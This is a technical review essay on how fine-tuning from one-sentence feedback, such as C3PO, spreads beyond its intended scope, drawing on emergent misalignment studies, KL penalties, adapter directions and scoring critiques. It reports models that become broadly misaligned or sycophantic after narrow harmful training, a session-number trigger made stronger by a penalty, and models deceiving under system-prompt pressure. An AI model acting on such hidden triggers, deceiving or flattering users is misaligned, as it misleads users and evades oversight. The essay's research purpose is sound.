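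Training on "keep my work emails short" would normally use no special system prompt, so it resembles the condition in which goblins spread most. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt and kept the mix of user requests the same. Only one of their experiments, on harmful advice, tested whether a behaviour learned on one kind of request spreads to another.

That experiment is relevant to feedback such as "be more concise with this user". The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice under system prompts that served as triggers, one of which only stated a session number. When asked general questions outside finance, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the session number and 48.8% without it. If a service marks one customer's requests with an account number and trains only on those requests, the new behavior could similarly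 spread to other customers.

A penalty on other changes largely confined the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues added the divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi_\theta$, both without the training prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's default context, with no added system prompt. In another version, called replay, they sampled the old model's answers in that context and trained on them alongside the new data. C3PO does something similar with prompts that the feedback doesn't cover. The table shows the results after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

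| Model | Method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The penalty also made the session number an effective trigger. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 48.8% to 3.3% without the session number and rose from 57.1% to 68.8% with it.

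Penalising changes to the model's answers in one context was therefore enough to protect many contexts that the penalty didn't cover. But the system prompt always gave the model an explicit cue for when to use the new behaviour. Requests for work emails provide a less uniform cue.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also found that ordinary examples help. They compared five ways to stop the effects of harmful training from spreading, including a KL penalty. Mixing in general training examples worked best overall when they chose them by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted the text.

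### Adapters that push in one direction

A LoRA adapter adds $BAx$ to a layer's output, so it could add something different for every input $x$. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that on several tasks the adapter adds nearly the same direction each time.

Researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on narrow examples and then asked it a different kind of question. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options that were never labeled "risky", and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. In other tasks, it had to identify a city from its distances to other places, or describe a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

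For each task, the researchers trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of two texts. One text was a training example and the other was an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleets. They compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring the sign, the similarities were almost always close to 1. The adapter's effect was therefore roughly

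$$BAx\approx a(x)\,v$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $a(x)$ is the strength of the push on that input.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also trained such vectors directly, without an adapter. On the tests for risk, cities and functions, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters. For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename that stood for the city or function, so those two tests don't show that adding it everywhere would have worked.

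If an adapter for "keep my work emails short" had a constant $a(x)$, it would push every answer toward brevity by the same amount. The cosine similarities don't show this because they ignore length. An adapter could push hard on the training example and barely at all on the passage about Nelson and still score close to 1. The similarities also ignore sign, so the adapter could even push the two in opposite directions. The comparison also used only one unrelated passage.

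The researchers' fourth task complicates the argument further. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added this vector at the final token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same type.

This is possible because later layers respond to the vector and the prompt together. A transformer's attention layers use a "query" at each token to select which earlier tokens to take information from. The vector seems to change the final token's queries so that they pick up information from any trigger in the prompt. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Both the model with the vector and the model with a LoRA adapter failed the broader test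 of whether they could report having a trigger.

A constant push inside a network can therefore change its answers in some cases and not others. The training data in this task included cases with and without the trigger, just as C3PO's data include both work emails and private ones. But a fixed trigger is probably easier to recognize than the difference between a work email to Priya in accounts and a private one to a landlord.

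### Efficiency, stability and a predictable spread

Most research on why training favours broad changes concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this general solution with one that stays within the training subject. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

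Efficiency here means how low the training loss can get with a weight change of a given size. In the invented model with four weights, the broad solution is more efficient. Stability means how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Each training step uses only a few examples, so it moves the weights partly at random, which makes it harder for training to stay at an unstable solution.

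Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate again, because a higher rate can move a model from one solution to another. No run fitted the advice equally well while staying much better aligned on other questions. The search was limited to one model and one data set, and it didn't include examples of where the bad advice should stop.

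Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern across five models from several families. They trained the models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable, in one subject. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other subjects. The two rates followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

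where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on a normal distribution. The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects, but most models and training settings fell near the same line. For unsafe medical advice and advice on do-it-yourself repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

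Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line, so less unsafe advice about repairs came with less unsafe advice about medicine. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, switching between LoRA and training all the weights changed the slope by at most 0.13. A developer who trains more gently on "keep my work emails short" might likewise get longer private emails only by accepting longer work emails.

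Training only the last three layers did more to contain unsafe advice, reducing the slope on the same model by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. Sycophancy, however, was nearly as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained.

Sycophancy concerns the manner of an answer, so it is closer to a style preference than unsafe advice is. The sycophancy line also predicted new models better. When fitted without one of the models, it explained a median of 94% of the variation in that model's results, compared with 67% for unsafe advice. All of these runs used SFT on examples of the target behaviour, with no examples of where the behaviour should not apply, so the line describes training without the kind of data C3PO uses.

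### Doubts about how general the spread is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) disputes that the effects of training on harmful data usually spread. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned on general prompts in both runs, and three others did in one of the two.

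Where misalignment did appear, it came late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, by the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance. These checkpoints may still have had some spillover that was too small to reach significance.

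Early stopping can be consistent with the finding that longer training only moves a model along a fixed line, because a line with a low intercept can also produce a late rise. With an invented intercept of −2 and a slope of 1, a model that shows the behaviour at a rate of 50% in the training subject would show it at a rate of only 2% elsewhere. At 95% in the training subject, the rate elsewhere would be 36%. The behaviour would look confined to the training subject for most of the run and then seem to spread suddenly.

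The distance between subjects probably also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training data were closer to the test. In their medical experiments, early stopping avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Work emails and private emails are much closer to each other than insecure code is to a general question, so early stopping may help less with email length.

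Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the effect of distance. Before training, they recorded a model's activations for the harmful training prompts and for 822 prompts from real users. After training, they had the model answer the users' prompts and scored how harmful the answers were. The closer a prompt's activations had been to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and data.

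That figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Still, the correlation was almost absent in the models before the harmful training, so the prompts alone don't explain it.

Li and colleagues present these results as evidence against the idea that harmful training gives a model a general evil persona. Models they simply told to be evil didn't show the same consistent effect of distance. They also found that changing the format of the data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

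Each adapter may push a model in one main direction, but different harmful data sets can produce different directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%.

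Spillover is still a problem for feedback even if it fades with distance. An answer about vaccines should then change less than an email to a grandmother, as it does in the invented model with four weights. But near-scope prompts would be affected most, and a short answer to one of those is also the hardest to recognize as an error.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern, about surface features of the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. Just 40 examples of safe advice appeared to reverse this, and the model then seemed resistant to further risky advice.

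The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. Length therefore accounts for much of the apparent recovery, but it doesn't account for the original spread, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. For feedback about style, a surface feature such as length may be what the user wants to change.

### From harmful data to style feedback

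Evidence from harmful data may understate how easily a style change spreads. A model trained on bad medical advice has to generalize from one kind of harmful content to another before it gives harmful answers on other subjects. Writing short private emails after training on short work emails only requires the model to do the same thing in a new setting. The sycophancy results fit this, since sycophancy spread more completely than unsafe advice did.

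There are also reasons to expect less spillover from feedback. The harmful data sets typically contain thousands of examples of the same kind of behavior, while C3PO uses at most 768 in-scope pairs for each piece of feedback. Nearly all the experiments on harmful data also used SFT. DPO may spread a change differently because it compares two answers to the same prompt. Stephan and colleagues tested plain DPO directly on style feedback.

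A model may also represent "harmful" much more strongly than any narrower idea, such as "harmful only about medicine", because its earlier safety training covered harm in general. We don't know whether "short" has the same advantage over "short in work emails". Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of broad and narrow solutions for misalignment, and we can't infer from a general preference for broad solutions how large the difference would be for email length.

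The case for spillover as the default is strongest when the training data contain only in-scope prompts. In the goblin experiments, replaying the old model's answers removed most of the spillover without weakening the habit where the researchers wanted it. If the same is true of work emails, a developer can overcome the default with boundary examples, but will have to supply them for every piece of feedback.

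## What the head-to-head measurements show

Replaying old answers kept the goblin habit in place, but those experiments tied the habit to a system prompt rather than a sentence of feedback. The 2024 experiment by Stephan and colleagues appears to be the only direct comparison of prompting, ordinary training and training with boundary examples on one-sentence feedback. They tested six methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so the scores are for a small model that was current in early 2024.

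The researchers used 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of them, including "When talking about cars, speak like a pirate", and GPT-4 wrote the rest, including "When describing consumer products, emphasize long-term impacts". Every piece names a subject, a task or a recipient, and none applies to everything a particular user asks. The results are therefore relevant to feedback like "keep my work emails short" but not to feedback like "be more concise with this user".

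Two of the six methods don't change the model's weights. Plain prompting gives the model the feedback with every request and tells it to apply the feedback only where relevant. Prompting with reasoning also has the model write two or three sentences about whether the feedback applies before it answers. The other four methods train on C3PO's data. Context distillation uses SFT on the revised answers to in-scope prompts, and a variant "with negatives" also trains on the old answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. DPO uses only the in-scope pairs, and C3PO uses its full loss.

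### How the scores work

For each test prompt $x$, the researchers compared the adapted model's answer with the original model's and scored the difference $s(x)$ on a scale from −1 to 1. For 14 of the human-written pieces of feedback, they could use a simple rule to check whether an answer followed the feedback. For example, one piece asked for "lol" in replies to friends' text messages, which a program can check by searching for the word. The score is 1 if only the adapted model's answer follows the feedback, −1 if only the original model's does, and 0 if both or neither do.

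For the other 86 pieces of feedback, GPT-4 read both answers and rated on a five-point scale which one implemented the feedback better. The researchers rescaled the rating to run from −1 to 1, so if the steps are equal, "better" counts as 0.5 and "much better" as 1.

They then computed three scores:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}s(x),\qquad S_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}|s(x)|,\qquad S_{\text{overall}}=\frac{S_{\text{in}}+(1-S_{\text{out}})}{2}$$

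Here $I$ contains the in-scope test prompts, and $U$ contains the near-scope and out-of-scope ones. $S_{\text{in}}$ measures adherence, so higher is better. $S_{\text{out}}$ measures change where there should be none, so lower is better. The published figures are averages over all the feedback.

Suppose GPT-4 rates a model trained on the feedback "keep my work emails short". On four work emails the scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so their average, $S_{\text{in}}$, is 0.625. On four other prompts, an email to a landlord gets shorter (0.5), a letter to a grandmother gets longer (−0.5), and two factual answers are unchanged (0). $S_{\text{out}}$ is the average of these scores with the signs ignored, or 0.25. The overall score is the average of $S_{\text{in}}$ and $1 - S_{\text{out}}$, which is (0.625 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.69.

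Both scores measure change from the old model. An in-scope score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model follows the feedback 60% of the time, because prompts where the old model already complied can't add to the score.

### What the six methods scored

| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompting with reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
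| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

In the ideal case, an unchanged model would score 0 on the first two measures and 0.5 overall. A model that applied the feedback perfectly to every prompt would score 1 on both measures and also get 0.5 overall. Prompting's overall score of 0.587 is therefore not far above what either of these useless models would get. Prompting produced the best adherence in the comparison, but it also changed answers outside the feedback's scope by about 0.5 on average, a full step on GPT-4's scale.

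Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted change, but adherence fell by 41% and the overall score stayed almost the same. Mistral may often have decided that feedback didn't apply when it did. The scores can't confirm this, because they don't distinguish a wrong decision from a right one carried out badly. The instructions also mention a "revised response", although there is no earlier response to revise, so better wording might have helped. Yoon and colleagues found the same basic difficulty in newer models with stored preferences.

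DPO on the in-scope pairs, which is C3PO without the SFT terms, did worse than an ideal unchanged model. Removing those terms more than tripled the unwanted change and lowered adherence from 0.563 to 0.326. The drop in adherence is harder to explain, because training a model to keep its old answers elsewhere should make it follow the feedback less, as happened with context distillation, where adding negatives lowered adherence from 0.470 to 0.367.

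One possible explanation is that unconstrained DPO damages the model in general. It produced the repetitive list of questions about the insurance chatbot, and a model that degraded may also follow the feedback poorly where it does apply. If so, C3PO's SFT terms both limit where the model applies the feedback and keep DPO from degrading the model.

The most informative comparison is between C3PO and context distillation with negatives, because both train on old answers to the same kinds of prompt and differ mainly in the loss they use for in-scope prompts. C3PO's use of DPO instead of SFT on those prompts raised adherence by 0.196 and unwanted change by only 0.017. That fits the two-policy derivation, in which DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ pushes the model well past the revised answers while SFT only imitates them. But the researchers describe searching for the best constraint weights only for C3PO,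 so context distillation with negatives might have scored better with weights of its own.

Stephan and colleagues report a margin for each score but don't define it. For the overall scores, it is ±0.024 for C3PO and ±0.021 for context distillation with negatives. These are probably standard errors, since standard deviations across 100 such different pieces of feedback would be much larger. If so, C3PO's lead of 0.09 over the next-best method is about 2.8 times the combined error. The differences between plain prompting and prompting with reasoning, and between the two forms of context distillation, are too small to distinguish from noise.

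Sample answers for the healthcare clinic feedback follow the same pattern. The context distillation and DPO models both answered the insurance chatbot request with questions and answers. C3PO's model replied with seven numbered steps, much like the original.

In the researchers' plot of individual pieces of feedback, unwanted change rose steeply with adherence for the older methods and much less steeply for C3PO. Part of the slope may come from differences in how noticeable the effects are. Pirate speech is obvious in any answer, so it can score near 1 both in and out of scope, while an emphasis on long-term impacts is easy to miss in both. But this can't explain why C3PO's line is flatter, because all the methods received the same feedback.

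### The claim of a 30% reduction

Stephan and colleagues claim in their abstract that C3PO follows feedback "comparably to in-context baselines while reducing overgeneralization by 30%". The table compares C3PO's out-of-scope score of 0.150 with each of the others.

| Compared with | Reduction in the score | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.353 | 70% |
| Prompting with reasoning | 0.096 | 39% |
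| Context distillation | 0.119 | 44% |
| Context distillation with negatives | −0.017 | −13% |
| DPO | 0.367 | 71% |

None of these reductions is 30%, and no single reading of the claim fits both that figure and comparable adherence. The closest match is the drop of 0.353 against plain prompting, if the claim means 30-odd points on a 100-point scale, but C3PO's adherence is 17% lower in that comparison. Averaging the two prompting methods makes adherence comparable, at 0.540 against 0.563, but the reduction is then 0.225, or 60%.

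The paper's introduction also reports that C3PO outperforms earlier methods by over 10% when both criteria count. This is correct as a relative gain, since 0.707 is about 15% above 0.617, but the absolute gain is only 9 points. If the researchers also meant the 30% as a relative figure, it greatly understates the improvement over plain prompting.

These scores come from the February 2024 preprint. Stephan and colleagues reworded the abstract for the version published later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference, but kept the 30% figure. They repeat it on the project's web page, where they describe the loss of adherence as minor. The scores are a better guide to the size of the effect than the percentage.

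### Noise that looks like spillover

Mistral's answers vary because the researchers sampled them at random. Two emails to the landlord from the unchanged model may differ in length, and GPT-4 may rate one as more concise. GPT-4's ratings also vary if the researchers sampled them the same way.

On in-scope prompts, these chance differences tend to cancel, because a positive score is as likely as a negative one. They can't cancel in $S_{\text{out}}$, which ignores the signs. If GPT-4 judged one answer "better" in a quarter of such pairs and saw no difference in the rest, a model with no training would get an out-of-scope score of 0.125. C3PO and context distillation with negatives scored close to that.

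The researchers report no comparison of the original model with itself, so the size of the noise is unknown. The lowest score in the table, 0.133, is roughly an upper limit on the noise, because real changes would normally add to it. An unchanged model would then score between 0.43 and 0.5 overall. If it scored 0.43, DPO's 0.405 (±0.037) would not be clearly worse than leaving the model unchanged.

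Some of C3PO's 0.150 is probably noise rather than spillover, so its true advantage over prompting may be larger than the measured one.

Ignoring the signs also mixes overgeneralization with noise. After the feedback "keep my work emails short", a private email that gets longer counts as much as one that gets shorter, though only the shorter one is overgeneralization. Averaging the existing ratings with their signs would separate the two without a new experiment, because noise would average out to about zero and overgeneralization would give a positive average.

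### How much each error should count

The overall score gives adherence and restraint equal weight, which is a judgment call, but most other weightings would give the same ranking. C3PO beat prompting with reasoning, plain context distillation and DPO on both measures, so it would rank above them under any weighting. Plain prompting would overtake C3PO only if adherence counted more than about 3.1 times as much as restraint.

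A user who cares mostly about avoiding unwanted change might do better to leave the model unchanged. If avoiding a unit of unwanted change is worth more than 3.75 times a unit of adherence, an ideal unchanged model scores better than C3PO. The noise in $S_{\text{out}}$ makes this threshold too low, but the comparison matters because most feedback applies to few requests. If one request in twenty is a work email, the model has nineteen chances to make an unwanted change for every chance to make a wanted one. Most of those nineteen requests would be unrelated to email, though, while half of the prompts used to measure $S_{\text{out}}$ were near-scope.

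A single score for near-scope and out-of-scope prompts also doesn't show whether answers changed equally in both groups. A score of 0.150 could mean the same small change in both, or no change in answers about vaccines and a larger change in letters to grandmothers. Stephan and colleagues chart the groups separately and find that C3PO greatly reduced the change in both.

*Memadapter* (2026), which covers assistants that let a remembered preference control the wrong decisions, avoids the weighting problem by passing an answer only if it is correct and doesn't let the preference control a decision outside its scope. A similar test for verbal feedback could pair each work email with a private one and count a success only when the work email gets shorter and the private one doesn't. A model that ignored the feedback and a model that applied it everywhere would both score 0 instead of 0.5.

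### What the scores leave out

$S_{\text{out}}$ measures changes only in the quality that the feedback mentions, because the researchers expected a model to change mostly in that quality. It therefore misses general damage. For example, if a model trained on "keep my work emails short" gave an answer about vaccines that was as long as before but less accurate, the answer would score 0.

In-scope answers can also get worse unnoticed. Stephan and colleagues print the brochure section that C3PO's model wrote about the clinic's work with schools. It is in question-and-answer form, as the feedback required, but the first answer ends with "These programs include:" and no list follows, and the same sentence about reaching a larger audience appears in two answers. A judge asked only whether the section follows the feedback could still give it full marks. The researchers' appendix includes a prompt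 for asking GPT-4 which of two answers is better overall, but they report no scores from it.

Research on a different problem suggests how much a narrow measure can miss. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) examines models that deceive only when the system prompt puts them under pressure. One remedy is to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. This removed the dependence on pressure, but the model also learned to disregard the system prompt more generally, including harmless instructions and personas, which measuring only deception would not have revealed.

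GPT-4, the judge, is instructed to decide which answer implements the feedback better "given the prompt". If the prompt is a request for an email to a landlord, GPT-4 might reasonably treat feedback about work emails as irrelevant and rate the two answers equal, even though one is much shorter. That would hide spillover, probably most often in near-scope cases. The researchers don't report checking GPT-4's ratings against people's, or swapping the order of the two answers to see whether the ratings changed.

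The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, which probably helped some methods more than others. C3PO and context distillation with negatives had trained on hundreds of similar near-scope prompts, while the prompted model had been given none. C3PO's lead over prompting might be smaller on requests from real users.

*ContextLift* (2026) shows how much the choice of test prompts matters. In experiments on emergent misalignment, mixing generic examples into the training reduced misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6%. Adding one sentence that pointed to the training subject to the test prompt brought the rate back up to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. The spread of misalignment had seemed almost eliminated only because the first test prompts lacked that cue.

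C3PO's near-scope prompts should contain some cues of this kind, such as the word "client" in a request for something other than an email, which makes its test harder than a test on random questions.

### Adding two adapters together

A user who corrects a model once will probably do it again. Stephan and colleagues tested whether separately trained corrections can work together, using 20 pieces of feedback in 10 pairs. They trained a LoRA adapter with C3PO for each piece, then added the two adapters of a pair, so that a layer's output became

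$$W_0x+B_1A_1x+B_2A_2x$$

Adherence hardly fell, and out-of-scope change was the same as with single adapters. If this held for longer lists, a service could train an adapter whenever feedback arrived and later remove any of them without retraining the others.

The result makes sense if C3PO works as intended, because an adapter that leaves answers alone outside its own domain shouldn't interfere with another adapter there. But the test combined only two adapters, and the researchers call it an initial investigation.

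The measure also averages over the two pieces of feedback, whereas a user would experience their combined effect. Suppose each adapter noticeably changes 10% of unrelated answers, independently of the others. Two adapters would then leave 81% of unrelated answers untouched, and twenty would leave only 12%. The average change per piece of feedback would be the same in both cases, so the score could stay constant while the share of unrelated answers with unwanted changes rose from 19% to 88%.

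Overlapping feedback is harder still. The collection includes a request for heart or kiss emojis in texts to a girlfriend and a ban on them in comments on male friends' posts. A text to the girlfriend is in scope for the request and near-scope for the ban, and the two adapters have opposite effects on emoji use. The researchers don't list their pairs, so we can't tell whether any overlapped this closely.

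Real users also give feedback in sequence, responding to what the model currently does. If the model's work emails have become too terse, a user might write "a bit longer than that", but an adapter trained from the original model would start from emails that had not yet been shortened.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of C3PO, or a comparison of the same methods, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Boundary examples limited overgeneralization in later models, both in the refusal data of López-Ávila and colleagues and in the goblin replay of Zhao and colleagues. Neither team started from one-sentence feedback or compared training with prompting.

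Some newer work trains preferences into a model's weights but mainly tests whether the model learned them. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods for correcting single facts in a model to store facts about a user, such as a love of hiking. Its stated objective requires the edited model to give exactly the same answer as before to every input that the edit doesn't concern.

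Huang and colleagues' main scores don't measure spillover. The first is the share of direct questions, such as "What's my hobby?", that the edited model answers correctly. The second covers rephrased and indirect questions, such as what to do at the weekend. For the third, an automatic judge checks whether answers in longer conversations show awareness of the preference. A model that mentioned hiking in every reply, including one about tax returns, could do well on all three. They report that edited models followed preferences better than prompted ones in long conversations, but this is little evidence of how the two compare on spillover.

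*PersonaEdit* (2026) also edits preferences into a model, one user at a time, and tests the edits by having the model choose among fixed options. It lists long-form dialogue, continual interaction and changing preferences as situations its tests don't fully capture. A test where the model only picks an option wouldn't show an unwanted habit such as writing terse private emails.

Newer models could change the ranking in either direction. A model that judges relevance better would help prompting most, because prompting relies on that judgement for every request. But it would also write better revisions and might learn a narrower distinction from the same near-scope examples, and both would help C3PO. Rerunning all six methods on one current model, and comparing the original model against itself to measure the noise, would cost little more than the 2024 experiment.

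## Who decides how far a sentence reaches

The 2024 comparison penalized methods for changing answers outside the feedback's scope. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, so its prompts determined where the scope ended in the closest cases. Calling a change "overgeneralization" assumes that the feedback has a correct scope, but a single sentence often leaves the scope unclear. A better loss function can't resolve this, because every loss takes the sorting of the prompts as given.

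Even feedback with an explicit domain can be ambiguous. In one example from Stephan and colleagues, the user wants only a code snippet in reply to "specific Python coding questions". Their in-scope prompts include a question about implementing backprop (the standard algorithm for training neural networks) in Python. A professional programmer might want just the code, but a student who gave the same feedback might still want an explanation.

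### Three readings of "be more concise with this user"

Suppose a customer called Dana asks an accounting company's chatbot how to export a report. She gets six paragraphs and complains about the length, so a staff member writes "be more concise with this user". The note could apply to every answer Dana gets, only to answers to how-to questions, or only until she asks for detail.

| Dana's next requests, in order | Every answer | How-to questions only | Until she asks for detail |
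|---|---|---|---|
| How do I add a second user? | Short | Short | Short |
| Why did my bill go up in May? | Short | Usual length | Short |
| How do I set up sales tax? Please explain in detail. | Short | Short | Usual length |
| How do I delete an old invoice? | Short | Short | Usual length |

Each reading needs different near-scope examples. If the note covers every answer, none of Dana's requests can be near-scope, so the examples have to come from other customers' requests. If it covers only how-to questions, her question about the bill is near-scope. If it lasts until she asks for detail, her question about deleting an invoice is near-scope, but only because of what she wrote before it. C3PO's prompts are single requests of one to three sentences, without the earlier conversation, so they can't represent that condition.

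The three data sets would therefore train three different models, and each could get a perfect score on tests built from its own reading. But if we test the "every answer" model on these four requests with labels for "how-to questions only", it shortens all three in-scope answers and also the one that should stay long. Its overall score by the 2024 formula is therefore 0.5, the same as for an ideal unchanged model. The "how-to" model would score 0.25 with labels for "until she asks for detail", although neither model has been badly trained.

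When a model applies feedback as broadly as possible, its answers can lose important information as well as a pleasant tone. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each question had two or three critical items that a good answer should contain. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the model's memory made all five models omit critical items more often. The share of answers with an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

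The answers could have been short without these omissions. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini included the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer. Dana might accept shorter wording everywhere but not missing warnings, so her feedback leaves unclear how much the answers should change, as well as in which domains.

A model can also adopt the broadest reading when nobody has expressed a lasting preference. In one of Cahyono's control conditions, the user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of these conversations, GLM-5.3 Flash saved a note that the user liked brevity, and the note would have applied to every later question.

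### When the prompt doesn't identify the user

Choosing a reading still leaves the problem of applying it to Dana alone. If Dana and another customer type the same question $x$, and nothing else in the input differs, a shared model must give both of them the same probabilities over answers. Suppose a developer uses SFT with short targets for Dana's copies of the question and usual answers for everyone else's. If Dana's copies make up a share $q$ of the data, the model with the lowest average loss is

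$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=q\,\pi_{\text{short}}(y\mid x)+(1-q)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{short}}$ produces the short answers and $\pi_0$ the usual ones. With equal numbers of each, every customer gets a short answer half the time. Giving Dana's examples less weight protects the others but also makes her own answers longer. More examples of the same kind can't help, since the model lacks the one fact that separates the two cases.

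A separate adapter, loaded only when Dana logs in, supplies that fact and leaves other customers' answers unchanged. A tag in the prompt also supplies it but is less secure, because behaviour trained under a tag can appear without it, as Zhao and colleagues showed in their experiment with session numbers.

Neither solution shows which of Dana's tasks the feedback covers. An account may also have several users. If Dana's accountant logs in with Dana's password, the tag identifies the account but not the person who complained.

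Data from other customers can't fill the gap either. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a study in which people preferred personalized answers to ordinary ones 62% of the time. Their comments showed that they often cared about the same broad qualities but differed on whether they wanted more or less of them. A service might learn from a thousand customers that answer length matters and still not know whether Dana wants long or short explanations of her bill.

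### Letting a model infer the scope

The best argument for inferring the scope of feedback is that users seldom explain what they mean, and a capable model can use the surrounding conversation. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which draws on interviews with chatbot users, reports that everyday feedback often lacks enough detail to act on and rarely goes beyond correcting the task at hand. A system that required users to state a precise scope would therefore get little usable feedback. But the same finding suggests starting with a narrow reading, since most people are probably thinking only of the answer in front of them.

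*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system in which the model sorts the feedback itself. The model splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if an answer without it would fail the request, and the model learns it as default behaviour. A point is a "Spec" if an answer without it would still be valid, and the model treats it as a refinement that applies only in some cases. Points that are unclear, conflicting or unrelated are "Null" and produce no positive update.

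By this test, Dana's complaint is normally a Spec, because six paragraphs can be a valid answer to a question that set no length. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, 43% of the points were Specs, 38% were Nulls and 19% were Fixes. Training every point into the default behaviour would therefore have applied most of them more broadly than the model's labels supported.

SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fixes and another on the Specs. The Specs adapter takes the request and a draft answer, then either keeps the draft or suggests a change. Training a single adapter on both kinds of feedback lowered Ministral3-14B's average score on MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, from 53.2 to 51.1. Removing the examples in which the draft should stay the same lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.7% to 57.6%, which is further evidence that a model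 needs examples of when to change nothing.

These scores measure general performance, so they don't show how often SLIFT interpreted a sentence the way the user meant it. SLIFT also bases its second decision only on the request and the draft. If Dana and another customer send the same request and get the same draft, SLIFT has no basis for shortening only Dana's.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash made a simpler decision about scope, judging whether each piece of real feedback should apply to every future user who asks the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, should not. The model answered yes for 47.9% of the feedback. A person reviewed 165 of the model's judgments, marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

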